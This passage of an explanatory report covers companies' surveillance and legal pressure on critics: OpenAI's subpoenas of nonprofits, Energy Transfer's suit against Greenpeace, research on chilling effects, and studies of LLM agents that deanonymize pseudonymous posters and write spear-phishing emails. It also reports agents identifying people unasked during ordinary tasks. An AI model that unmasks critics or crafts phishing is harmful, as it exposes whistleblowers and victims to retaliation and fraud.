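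OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plans. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists The Midas Project, Encode, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the Future of Life Institute. Several were tiny; Encode had three full-time employees, and The Midas Project had one, its founder Tyler Johnston.

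OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests the company had made to Encode, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter by a critic of the company, reproduces them. Six concerned Musk, other named parties such as Meta and its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further, asking for:

- the name of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates;
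- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and possible changes to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53, a Californian bill on AI safety that Encode was supporting, or about its potential effect on OpenAI.

A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home while he was having dinner with his wife. At the time, California's legislature was still debating SB 53, which included protections for whistleblowers. Calvin said OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a post by Johnston of The Midas Project, who said that OpenAI had in practice asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. The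 group had published a report based partly on confidential conversations with former employees, so complying could have exposed those sources.

Goldman also reported criticism from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

Johnston did not have to hand over everything OpenAI had asked for, but the subpoena still left him unable to buy legal insurance. Every insurer he tried refused, and at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston told Field. An insurer can refuse a client simply because a lawsuit looks likely, so OpenAI could leave a critic more exposed to the next lawsuit without winning in court or even intending this result.

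##### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon said that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief in support of Musk, and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was paying for the criticism. He called subpoenas routine in litigation, and said that lawyers ordinarily ask for "all" documents first and then negotiate. He also said that the firm delivering the subpoena had called Calvin in advance, and that OpenAI had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it. However, OpenAI had asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements of the bill.

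The suspicion about Musk had some basis in at least one case, since he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Kwon described The Midas Project as newly formed after Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. That means it was founded around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, so Kwon was roughly right about the date. But the timing is very weak evidence that Musk was funding it, and Johnston said he had never taken Musk's money.

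Some of OpenAI's other evidence was even weaker. It suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* repeats an explanation from the elderly couple behind the company, who said they had named it after the street's former name.

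##### The courts' response

On 29 August 2025, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any role Meta and Zuckerberg had in it (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Field quotes a judge who had earlier allowed such discovery but was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was seeking.

This rebuke did not settle whether OpenAI could demand the nonprofits' records, and no court appears to have ruled on that. Encode refused to hand over documents and says OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said discovery had closed. OpenAI could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena but apparently did not, which suggests it did not badly need the documents or did not expect to win. Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) described both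 sides as losing the moral high ground.

#### Energy Transfer and Greenpeace

Energy Transfer, the pipeline company that had hired TigerSwan at Standing Rock, filed a federal racketeering suit against Greenpeace in 2017. After a judge dismissed it in 2019, the company sued again in a North Dakota state court, accusing three Greenpeace organisations of encouraging illegal acts during the protests and of defaming the company. Greenpeace said it had played a minor part in a protest led by Native Americans, and called the suit an attempt to silence it.

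In March 2025 a jury found against Greenpeace and awarded Energy Transfer about $667 million. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slashes Greenpeace $667 Million Pipeline Verdict by Half* (2025) reported that the verdict had threatened to push the organisation towards bankruptcy. In October Judge James Gion reduced the award to about $345 million. KSJB reported that he removed the damages for trespass and property abuse, cut those for defamation from $250 million to $50 million, and kept $149 million for harm on the ground. Energy Transfer said it would ask the state's supreme court to restore some of the damages he had cut, ICT reported.

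Greenpeace asked for a new trial, partly on the grounds that the jury pool was biased. Many people in Morton County, where the trial took place, had bad memories of the protests, and the local economy depends on the energy industry. Before the trial, residents also received mailings criticising the protests. A committee of lawyers who observed the whole trial called it fundamentally unfair, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace's rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). The committee calls itself independent, but one member, Steven Donziger, has spent years in litigation against the oil company Chevron.

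On 2 November 2026, Gion denied Greenpeace's request for a new trial. He noted that every juror had promised under oath to be impartial, and left the alleged legal errors to the appeal court, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Energy Transfer said the order confirmed what a unanimous jury had found. Greenpeace plans to appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

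Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, accusing it of abusing the American courts. In June, *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (Drugmand, 2026) reported progress in that case. In August, after a decision by North Dakota's supreme court, Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the North Dakota suit lacked a legal basis. He also barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict.

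### A test for abusive discovery

Neither a company's assurance that a demand is routine nor a critic's complaint that it is frightening settles whether the demand is legitimate. Four questions about the demand itself are more useful:

1. **Relevance:** Would the information help a court decide a claim that is actually before it?
2. **Breadth:** Did the company limit the demand to that claim, or does it also cover the critic's donors, sources and political work?
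3. **Timing:** Does the progress of the case explain when the demand arrived, or does it fit better with a vote or ruling that the critic was trying to influence?
4. **Alternatives:** Could the company have found the answer in public records, obtained it from its opponent in the case, or simply asked?

US federal rules already require discovery to be relevant and proportionate, and require lawyers to avoid imposing an undue burden on people they subpoena. Timing is the weakest evidence of whether a company is using a subpoena to intimidate a critic, because courts set much of the timetable. The breadth of the request and whether the company could get the information elsewhere are better evidence, because the company chooses what to ask for and whom to ask.

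#### Applying it to OpenAI

OpenAI's request for records of any donations from Musk to Encode was reasonable because it was narrow and bore on the claim that he was harassing the company. Its demand for everything about SB 53 was not reasonable, because the bill's effect on OpenAI had no clear bearing on whether Musk had harassed it. Kwon's point that lawyers start broad and then negotiate has merit, but it applies better to disputes between large companies. A group with three employees has to pay a lawyer to negotiate or find one who will work for free, as Encode did.

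The timing fits both accounts. A process server came to Johnston's home on 19 August, soon after the judge let OpenAI's claims proceed, but also while legislators were debating SB 53 and state officials were deciding whether to approve the restructuring.

The strongest point against OpenAI is that it had other ways to learn about the subpoenaed groups' funding. It could ask Musk for records of his donations. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, pointed out that Encode's brief had already included funding information and that three of the other groups had filed no brief in the case. Johnston said The Midas Project's tax filing would have shown income of less than $75,000 the previous year.

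The broadest requests look abusive, though the narrow ones about Musk mostly do not. Even the broad requests don't prove that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist quoted by thezvi, thought that aggressive outside lawyers might have drafted the requests with little supervision. But Kwon defended the requests after seeing the complaints, and from then on the company was responsible for them, whoever had written them.

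#### Applying it to Energy Transfer

Energy Transfer's demands for evidence from Greenpeace are harder to object to, since Greenpeace was the defendant and the case was about its conduct. The company also subpoenaed unpublished material from Unicorn Riot, a small media collective that had filmed the protests. This may well have been relevant, but the demand put a news organisation's sources at risk, and a Minnesota appeal court let the collective withhold the material under a state law protecting journalists.

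The more important dispute is over the suit itself, and the same questions apply to it with some adjustment. Energy Transfer had suffered real damage, and a jury accepted that Greenpeace was partly to blame, which makes the company's case stronger than OpenAI's suspicion of a hidden funder. The suit's timing after the protests proves little, because claims for damages always follow the damage.

The case's breadth is a greater problem. Thousands of people had protested, many with no connection to Greenpeace, and the judge threw out nearly half of what the jury had awarded. Energy Transfer could have concentrated on people who had personally damaged its property, though few of them could have paid much. Its chairman, Kelcy Warren, said in a 2017 television interview that money was not his main objective and that he wanted to send a message. Deterring arson is legitimate, but a $345 million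 judgment will also deter groups that had no plans to commit it.

Greenpeace will have spent about nine years defending itself even if the North Dakota Supreme Court overturns the verdict. If the court upholds it, Energy Transfer will have shown that its claim was legally sound, and the size of the award will remain the best argument that the suit punished Greenpeace for more than its wrongdoing.

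## Whether surveillance silences critics

Many critics have won despite a company's spying, so it is unclear whether surveillance suppresses oversight or only accompanies disputes that would have ended the same way without it. The company can use what it learns against critics, for example to dismiss organisers or prepare a reply, and people who know or suspect that the company is watching may keep quiet. The second harm is harder to measure because nobody records the complaints that workers decide not to make.

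### How the chilling effect works

A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful speech or association because they fear surveillance or punishment. Suppose a warehouse worker notices a new camera above the table where colleagues discuss forming a union. She assumes that managers look at the footage and will cut her shifts if they see her there, so she stops sitting at the table. Some of her colleagues begin to suspect that she is reporting on them. In this sequence, people who know or suspect that they are being watched expect a penalty and withdraw, and trust within the group declines. The effect can stop at any of these steps. For example, a worker who already has a better job offer may see the camera and not care.

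Fear of nonlegal penalties can also silence people. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) contrasts two accounts by legal scholars. Frederick Schauer attributed chilling effects mainly to unclear laws and the fear of prosecution, while Daniel Solove added the fear of embarrassment, exposure and being seen as deviant. Solove's account fits companies better, since they can't prosecute people but can dismiss or expose them.

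*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the decision to keep quiet. An authority, which may be a government or a company, punishes any dissent it observes and does not tolerate. Each individual wants to express some amount of dissent, from 0 to 1. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the authority observes it with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*a*, where *v* is the level of surveillance and *a* is the amount of dissent the individual expresses.

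Suppose an employer dismisses anyone it catches expressing any criticism. An employee loses 1 if dismissed and gains 2*a* from expressing dissent, where *a* is the employee's desired level of dissent. Without surveillance (*v* = 0), the expected loss from speaking is *a*, which is always less than the gain of 2*a*, so everyone speaks freely. At *v* = 0.5, only employees whose desired dissent is above one third speak, and at *v* = 1 the threshold rises to one half.

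In this example, mildly unhappy employees fall silent first, while the most determined critics carry on. Counting only the prominent activists who still speak would miss this effect, and the remaining critics would look more extreme than the workforce as a whole. If surveillance is imperfect and the punishment grows with the offence, however, employees still make small complaints and the strongest critics tone theirs down.

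The model also implies that an authority can silence any population by watching everything, tolerating nothing and making a severe enough threat. If people believe the threat, the authority never has to punish anyone. However, in simulations where a moderate authority adjusted its policy step by step, people willing to withstand punishment early on could deter it from becoming harsher. Union members may also be harder for a company to silence than the model implies, because they can agree to act together and share the risk, while the individuals in the model decide separately.

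### Evidence from union elections

American union elections offer some of the most direct evidence about companies, because each one ends in a count of votes. *No Holds Barred* (Bronfenbrenner 2009) uses survey answers from the lead union organiser in 562 of 1,004 randomly sampled elections, held between 1999 and 2003 in workplaces with at least 50 eligible voters. *In Solidarity* (Bronfenbrenner 2022), testimony to a US House committee, gives preliminary results from a similar survey of 286 later elections.

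| | 1999–2003 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which organisers reported surveillance | 14% | 32% |
| Union win rate with surveillance | 58% | 59% |
| Union win rate without it | 48% | 73% |
| Elections in which organisers reported attempts to infiltrate their committee | 28% | 16% |
| Union win rate with such attempts | 44% | 38% |
| Union win rate without them | 51% | 75% |

Organisers have a stake in the dispute and may exaggerate what an employer did to them. Bronfenbrenner argues that employers would not honestly report their own illegal acts and that workers might be too frightened to answer. She also says labour board documents have repeatedly confirmed organisers' accounts. But organisers cannot report surveillance they never noticed, so she thinks the recent figures greatly undercount it.

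In the earlier survey, unions won more often when the employer spied on workers. This could be chance, since the win rate with surveillance comes from only about 79 elections, or it could mean that spying backfires. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Organized Labor Concedes* points to a similar pattern for harassment of activists, and argues that threats make supervisors look untrustworthy and can drive workers towards the union.

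A third possibility is that employers spy more when they expect to lose. Bronfenbrenner suggests they may save their most aggressive tactics for union drives with a good chance of success. Win rates can be misleading. In an extreme example from the same survey, unions won 91 per cent of the elections in which the employer filed objections to the result, presumably because employers seldom object to elections they have won.

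This kind of selection could hide real harm. Suppose that, without surveillance, unions win 80 per cent of elections after strong drives and 40 per cent after weak ones. Surveillance cuts the chance of winning by 10 percentage points in both groups. If there are 100 drives of each kind, and employers spy on 50 of the strong ones but only 10 of the weak ones, unions will win 63 per cent of the elections with surveillance and 54 per cent of those without it, even though surveillance reduced their chances wherever employers used it.

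The later survey shows the opposite gap, but that doesn't prove surveillance works either. In 13 per cent of those elections the employer ran no campaign against the union, and unions won 90 per cent of them. Leaving them out narrows the gap between elections with and without surveillance only from 14 points to 12. The remaining gap may reflect hostile employers' other tactics. In the earlier survey employers used an average of about 11 tactics, and 57 per cent threatened to close the workplace.

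The gap for infiltration in the later survey is much larger, at 37 points. It is probably too large to be due to chance, although only about 46 elections involved reported attempts. However, organisers who lost an election may look harder for an infiltrator than those who won.

Bronfenbrenner's account of a union drive at Rugby Manufacturing in 2000 shows why the effect of surveillance is hard to isolate. After managers heard about the drive, they called supervisors to a Saturday meeting to learn how to identify union supporters. Supervisors then drew workers into casual conversations and recorded the results on a chart. The company also threatened workers, laid some off and lobbied others as often as twice a day. The union lost by 48 votes to 31. The chart might have done the union little harm if the company had not also been willing to threaten and lay off workers.

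To measure the effect of surveillance alone, researchers would need to compare employers who spied with employers who ran similar campaigns without spying, and the decision to spy would have to be unrelated to the union's strength. The surveys do not provide such a comparison.

Official complaints show how often unions object to surveillance, but not how it affects the vote. *Unlawful* (2019), a report by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports stronger union rights, matched 3,620 election filings from 2016 and 2017 to charges against the same employers. In 13.9 per cent of cases, someone had accused the employer of spying or creating the impression of it. These are allegations, and in Bronfenbrenner's earlier sample slightly under half of surveillance allegations ended in a settlement or a ruling at least partly against the employer. Many incidents also never lead to a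 charge, because the penalties are weak and a charge can delay an election the union expects to win.

### Evidence from government surveillance

Studies of government surveillance can better isolate its effect, but the circumstances they examine are less like those of a company's critics. Penney used newspapers' June 2013 publication of Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency as a natural experiment. If the news frightened people, they should have read less about sensitive subjects. Penney tracked 48 Wikipedia articles on topics that the US government associated with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", for 32 months.

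Average monthly views were 19.5 per cent lower after the disclosures. Since readers might have been losing interest anyway, Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the drop between them. The drop was about 30 per cent for all the articles, and just under 25 per cent without the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge traffic during two conflicts in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

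Wikipedia's overall traffic also dropped by about 15 per cent that June, so a chilling effect could explain only the remaining 10 percentage points or so. Penney therefore added comparison groups. Views of articles about infrastructure fell by only 2 per cent, and views of the most popular articles showed no clear change. Views of articles about security agencies, which are a closer match, fell by 19 per cent in one version of the analysis and 7 per cent in another, though neither fall was clearly distinguishable from chance. Views of the most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26 and 25 per cent in the same two versions, which puts the extra drop anywhere between 7 and 18 percentage points. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look larger.

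Other studies have had mixed results. Penney cites one by Marthews and Tucker, who found a 5 per cent drop in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms after the Snowden disclosures. But he also cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online did not change how people behaved. The disclosures probably discouraged some reading, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

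Wikipedia readers had little reason to expect a penalty, and Penney found no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for reading such articles. An employee who criticises an employer faces a more obvious risk, but may also have more reason to speak. A reader loses almost nothing by skipping an article about dirty bombs, while a worker who says nothing about unsafe scaffolding may have to keep working on it. The Wikipedia result therefore makes a chilling effect among companies' critics more plausible, but does not show how large it would be.

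#### Economists and flagged words

A more recent study, *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), examined people whose income was at stake. In early 2025, a list of words flagged by the US government became public. The study found that economists at universities more dependent on federal money then produced less work on gender, race and the environment that used those words, compared with other economists in the United States and Britain.

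The government also cancelled grants, which could have reduced this work directly. But the researchers found a similar result when they excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, and they think self-censorship is the better explanation. Some of the economists may have kept studying the same topics but changed their vocabulary, which would be a smaller loss.

Like the government in this study, a company can give or withhold money. Companies fund academics who study their products, and those academics could become similarly cautious without being threatened. The study is weaker evidence about critics who do not depend on the company.

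#### Informers in East Germany

The best evidence on trust comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, relied on ordinary citizens who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Comparing heavily and lightly watched places can mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted each other. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) partly addresses this problem by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border. The Stasi's regional offices had different strategies for controlling their territory, so these counties could have different numbers of informers for administrative reasons.

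After Germany reunified in 1990, people in counties that had had more Stasi informers trusted each other and public institutions less, and had lower incomes and higher unemployment. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, which summarizes an earlier version of the research, reports that they trusted strangers less and that fewer of them voted.

Corporate spying can damage trust in the same way the Stasi's did, when people discover that a colleague or friend was an informer. The typewriter workers in Hartford found out that their union's secretary worked for a detective agency. Many East Germans learned who had informed on them only after the Stasi's files opened in 1992, so some of the damage to trust may have come from finding out about the spying rather than from the spying itself. No company has had the Stasi's powers, however, and a few infiltrators in a campaign group are unlikely to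 affect an entire county decades later.

### Critics who won anyway

Several of the best-known targets of corporate surveillance succeeded. The United Auto Workers organised General Motors despite Pinkerton's spies, Ralph Nader gained from the exposure of the company's detectives, and cities and states kept suing oil companies after climate campaigners were hacked. Starbucks workers organised more than 200 American stores between December 2021 and September 2022, despite what Bronfenbrenner describes as aggressive opposition, including surveillance.

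These cases show that surveillance does not always silence critics. They are weaker evidence that it has no effect, since nobody knows how many Starbucks workers kept quiet, or how much sooner the auto workers would have won without spies. Famous critics are also unusually determined, and in the model of Daymude and colleagues, such critics are the last to fall silent when everyone faces the same punishment. Nader also had the support of a Senate subcommittee, and the climate campaigners had that of state attorneys general, while a lone safety representative on a building site has no such allies.

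A victory may also come too late for the people who began the campaign. Workers at Rugby did unionise in 2007, but with a different union. The labour board had ordered the company to reinstate 16 people who lost their jobs during the first drive and to pay them a total of more than $217,000. Only one returned, and most of the others had moved away to find work.

### Secret and visible surveillance

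Secret surveillance cannot frighten critics, but it can still help the company. Most workers on Ian Kerr's construction blacklist did not know about it, so fear of it could not have kept many workers quiet, but some still lost work because of it. Secrecy can even make surveillance more useful, because campaigners who don't know that someone is reading their email have no reason to stop discussing their strategy there. A company could therefore truthfully say that its critics were as outspoken as ever while using their messages to defeat them.

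Visible surveillance can frighten people even when it gives the company no information. In 2000, according to charges cited by Bronfenbrenner, managers at a Kentucky plant of the bakery company Earthgrains showed workers a list that supposedly revealed how their colleagues would vote on a union. Such a list could intimidate workers even if the managers had made it up. The American labour board's guide, quoted by the Economic Policy Institute, gives "pretending to spy" on union gatherings as an example of illegal conduct.

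A company can't easily get the full benefit of both gathering information on its critics and silencing them through surveillance. Once critics know the company is listening, they say less, and what they do say may be meant for it to hear. If a secret operation leaks, the company loses a source of information and risks turning its target into a hero, though it may silence some people who wonder what else it knows.

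Software that reads staff messages could change this trade-off, because employees often have to discuss their work on their employer's systems, even when they know about the software. They would also have no way to check what it flags or who sees the results, so announcing it could silence some of them even if the company never switched it on.

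## Cost as a limit on surveillance

Until recently, a company that wanted to watch a critic had to pay someone to do it. General Motors paid detectives to sit in union meetings, and McDonald's hired two firms to watch one small group. Each extra target took more hours of skilled work, so companies had a reason to leave most critics alone even where no law stopped them.

*Structural protection* is privacy that exists because intrusion takes too much effort or money, not because a law forbids it. The idea comes from the legal scholar Harry Surden, who observed in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) that a fence and a trespass law both keep people off land, the fence by making entry difficult and the law by punishing it. Fences are deliberate, but other barriers are by-products of the technology of the time. Court files, for example, were public and could contain bank details, but finding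 them meant visiting a records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so there was little need for a law against it. The protection disappeared once courts put searchable files online, although no legislature had voted to remove it.

Surden calls this a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a law. While it lasts, a cost barrier can protect people better than a law, which can only threaten to punish an intruder afterwards. But the barrier can vanish quickly, and people may not have realised that they relied on it. It is also indiscriminate. The cost of searching court files, for example, deterred historians as well as thieves. Surden therefore recommends that lawmakers who replace a lost barrier forbid only the harmful conduct.

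### The price of following a car

Justice Samuel Alito made a similar argument in the Supreme Court case *US v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device, but Alito, writing for four justices, thought the length of the tracking mattered more. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

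Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They started from an estimate that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Following someone covertly around the clock takes about five agents, so that one can always take over from another.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
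| Five cars with one agent each | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36 | $240 |

Following a suspect with five cars for 28 days costs $184,800 (672 hours at $275 an hour). Tracking the suspect by GPS costs $240, which covers $200 for the agents' time in fitting and removing the device and a $40 monthly fee. Using the cars is 770 times as expensive. When *Jones* was decided, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. Bankston and Soltani estimate that it would have needed 15,000 agents to follow that many people covertly, more than the 13,785 it employed.

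"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes a rule for courts that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. Tracking by beeper costs more than a third as much as using five cars, so it passes. A beeper costs almost 300 times as much as GPS, so GPS fails. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions, including one in 1983 that allowed police to follow a car by beeper.

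Bankston and Soltani admit that ten is a somewhat arbitrary number. Their rule compares each technique with the previous generation of technology, so it could miss a gradual decline in cost. Two successive fivefold falls would cut the price by 96 per cent, but neither would break the rule unless a court treated them as a single change. Their figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the information or using it, which matters a good deal when a company is doing the surveillance.

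### Whether the argument applies to companies

The Fourth Amendment does not restrain companies, so a court could not use the ten-times rule against a private detective. But the argument about cost applies no matter who is watching. Surden's examples include anyone who reads a court file or scans the contents of a stranger's briefcase. Alito wrote that people had not expected "law enforcement agents and others" to record a car's every movement. That case was only about the police, however, so "and others" is weak support for applying the argument to private surveillance.

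A company can weigh the price of surveillance against what a critic might cost it. If one organiser could delay a pipeline by a month, spending $184,800 to follow that organiser may seem cheap. Cost therefore never did much to protect critics as prominent as Ralph Nader or Greenpeace. It mainly protected people whom companies did not think worth the money, such as employees who complained online under false names.

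The British construction blacklist gives some idea of what companies do when checking people is cheap. Ian Kerr charged his clients about £2 a name, and they checked applicants routinely. One industry can't show how all companies would behave, but this case suggests that some had been held back more by the price of checking than by moral objections to it.

When a practical barrier to police surveillance disappears, judges can replace it by requiring a warrant. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how the Supreme Court did this in 2018 for a week of phone location records, and in June 2026 for even short periods of location history. It also describes how federal agencies avoid the requirement by buying similar data from commercial brokers. Companies, which never needed a warrant, can buy from brokers too.

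### The price of putting a name to an account

Many people criticise companies under pseudonyms. *Deanonymization*, or linking a pseudonymous account to a real person, used to take a skilled investigator hours of work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026) reported that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do it automatically. The team, led from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, used a system that summarises what a person has revealed, looks for people who fit, compares the most likely candidates, and gives a name only if it is confident enough.

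The researchers tested one version on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew their identities. The researchers removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent what was left. It correctly named 226 people, named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in nearly all the others.

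The system correctly identified 67 per cent of all targets (its *recall*). Of the 251 identifications it made, 226 were correct, or 90 per cent (its *precision*). Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". Someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, but a nervous whistleblower would avoid mentioning an employer or a home town. The agent did worse in two small tests on Reddit, a much larger discussion site. It correctly identified 13 of 25 academics and misidentified five, and it identified only 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers.

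People who write more are also easier to identify. In another test, the researchers divided each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and had the system match the sets. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3 per cent of users whose two sets had only one film in common, but 48 per cent of those whose sets shared at least ten. A critic who posts every day is therefore probably much more exposed than one who posts a single complaint.

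Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested more recent models on a different kind of text. They created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, left out the names, and asked AI systems to identify the subjects. The five best set-ups each succeeded about 47 or 48 per cent of the time. These subjects were not typical either, since all of them had talked about themselves publicly on Reddit. Two of the five set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. If a company did this, no AI provider would be in a position to notice and stop it.

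A company may even get names without asking for them. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to individuals while doing ordinary tasks that did not require it. A manager who asks only for a summary of online complaints could learn who wrote them.

#### An example with 5,000 critics

If a company wanted to identify 5,000 pseudonymous critics, and each took an investigator four hours, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. At $50 an hour, the figure Bankston and Soltani use for an FBI agent, it would cost $1 million. At $1 to $4 a profile, an AI system would cost $5,000 to $20,000, which is 50 to 200 times less. Even if an investigator needed only one hour per person, the AI system would be at least 12 times cheaper.

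At these prices, identifying a stranger costs the company roughly what Kerr's clients paid to look up one name, and nobody has to spend decades filling in cards first.

Checking the results would reduce the company's savings. At the rates in the Hacker News test, the system would produce about 3,700 names. Having an investigator spend half an hour on each would add about $93,000, several times the cost of the search itself. The company would then save about 90 per cent of the cost of doing everything by hand, compared with at least 98 per cent if it skipped the checks.

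### Naming the wrong people

Everyone in the Hacker News test had a LinkedIn profile for the agent to find. A company will often ask a narrower question, such as which of its anonymous critics are employees. Most of the critics' accounts may belong to outsiders, and the system could wrongly attribute any of these to an employee.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this problem:

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

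Here *π* is the share of accounts that really do belong to employees. *T* is the share of those accounts that the system names correctly, and *W* is the share to which it gives the wrong name. *F* is the share of outsiders' accounts that it wrongly attributes to an employee. The Hacker News test gives about 67 per cent for *T* and 7 per cent for *W*. It gives no figure for *F*, so assume 5 per cent. For 5,000 accounts, the results are:

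| Accounts that belong to employees | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,343 | 370 | 90% |
| 500 | 334 | 262 | 56% |
| 50 | 33 | 251 | 12% |

The system works equally well in all three rows, but if only 50 of the accounts belong to employees, about seven out of eight of the names it gives are wrong. The people wrongly named may never have written about the company, and would not know why their managers had stopped trusting them.

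A company can reduce these errors by accepting only the most confident answers, but it will then miss most of the people it is looking for. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could keep 90 per cent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but that it would then find about 9 per cent of the real matches. If 50 employees were among the accounts, the company would correctly name four or five of them and probably make no more than one wrong identification.

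Wen and Li also found that a model's stated confidence was a useful filter. In six of their set-ups, 18 to 45 per cent of all the names were right, but this rose to 89 to 97 per cent when they counted only answers the model had marked as high-confidence. Another model's labels were much less reliable, and only 44 per cent of the answers it marked "high" rather than "very high" were right. A company would have to test its system on people whose identities it already knew before relying on such labels.

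Whether a company takes this trouble will depend on who its mistakes harm. A company that sues the wrong person may lose in public, but one that quietly turns down the wrong job applicant loses very little, and the applicant probably never finds out why. Kerr's clients kept paying for his service even though some of the cards contained guesses.

Staff may also trust the system too much. Just Security warns that intelligence analysts tend to assume a computer's output is correct, and may fear blame for ignoring a real warning more than for acting on a false one. A corporate security team looking for the source of a leak would be under similar pressure.

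### The price of a convincing message

AI has also made *spear phishing* cheaper. Spear phishing is tailored to the recipient, as many of the emails to Exxon's opponents were, and it used to require someone to study each victim.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 volunteers each received one of four kinds of email. Ordinary scam emails persuaded 12 per cent of their recipients to click on a link. The rate was 54 per cent for emails that human experts had tailored, and the same for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve, because the volunteers were expecting marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field.

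*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a larger experiment under more realistic conditions, in which about 7,700 people at a university received phishing emails as part of its security training. The click rate was 3.9 per cent for generic emails, 10.0 per cent for AI-tailored ones and 24.2 per cent for ones tailored by a person. The human writers did much better than the AI system, but the researchers deliberately used a simple one that ran on their own computers and read only the first five search results for each person.

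The AI system still cost far less per person deceived. Czybik and colleagues needed about $150 to cover all 3,310 people for whom they had found public information. At a 10 per cent click rate, that is about 45 cents a click. If a human writer spends half an hour on each email, at $50 an hour, each click costs about $103. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of the writing alone at between $0.002 and $0.004 an email.

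These experiments measured only whether people clicked. An attacker would still have to obtain a password, read the stolen messages and find a use for them, all while committing a crime. Hired hackers charge for the risk as well as the work, so cheaper phishing messages would lower only the part of their price that covers the work.

### From cheap information to cheap suppression

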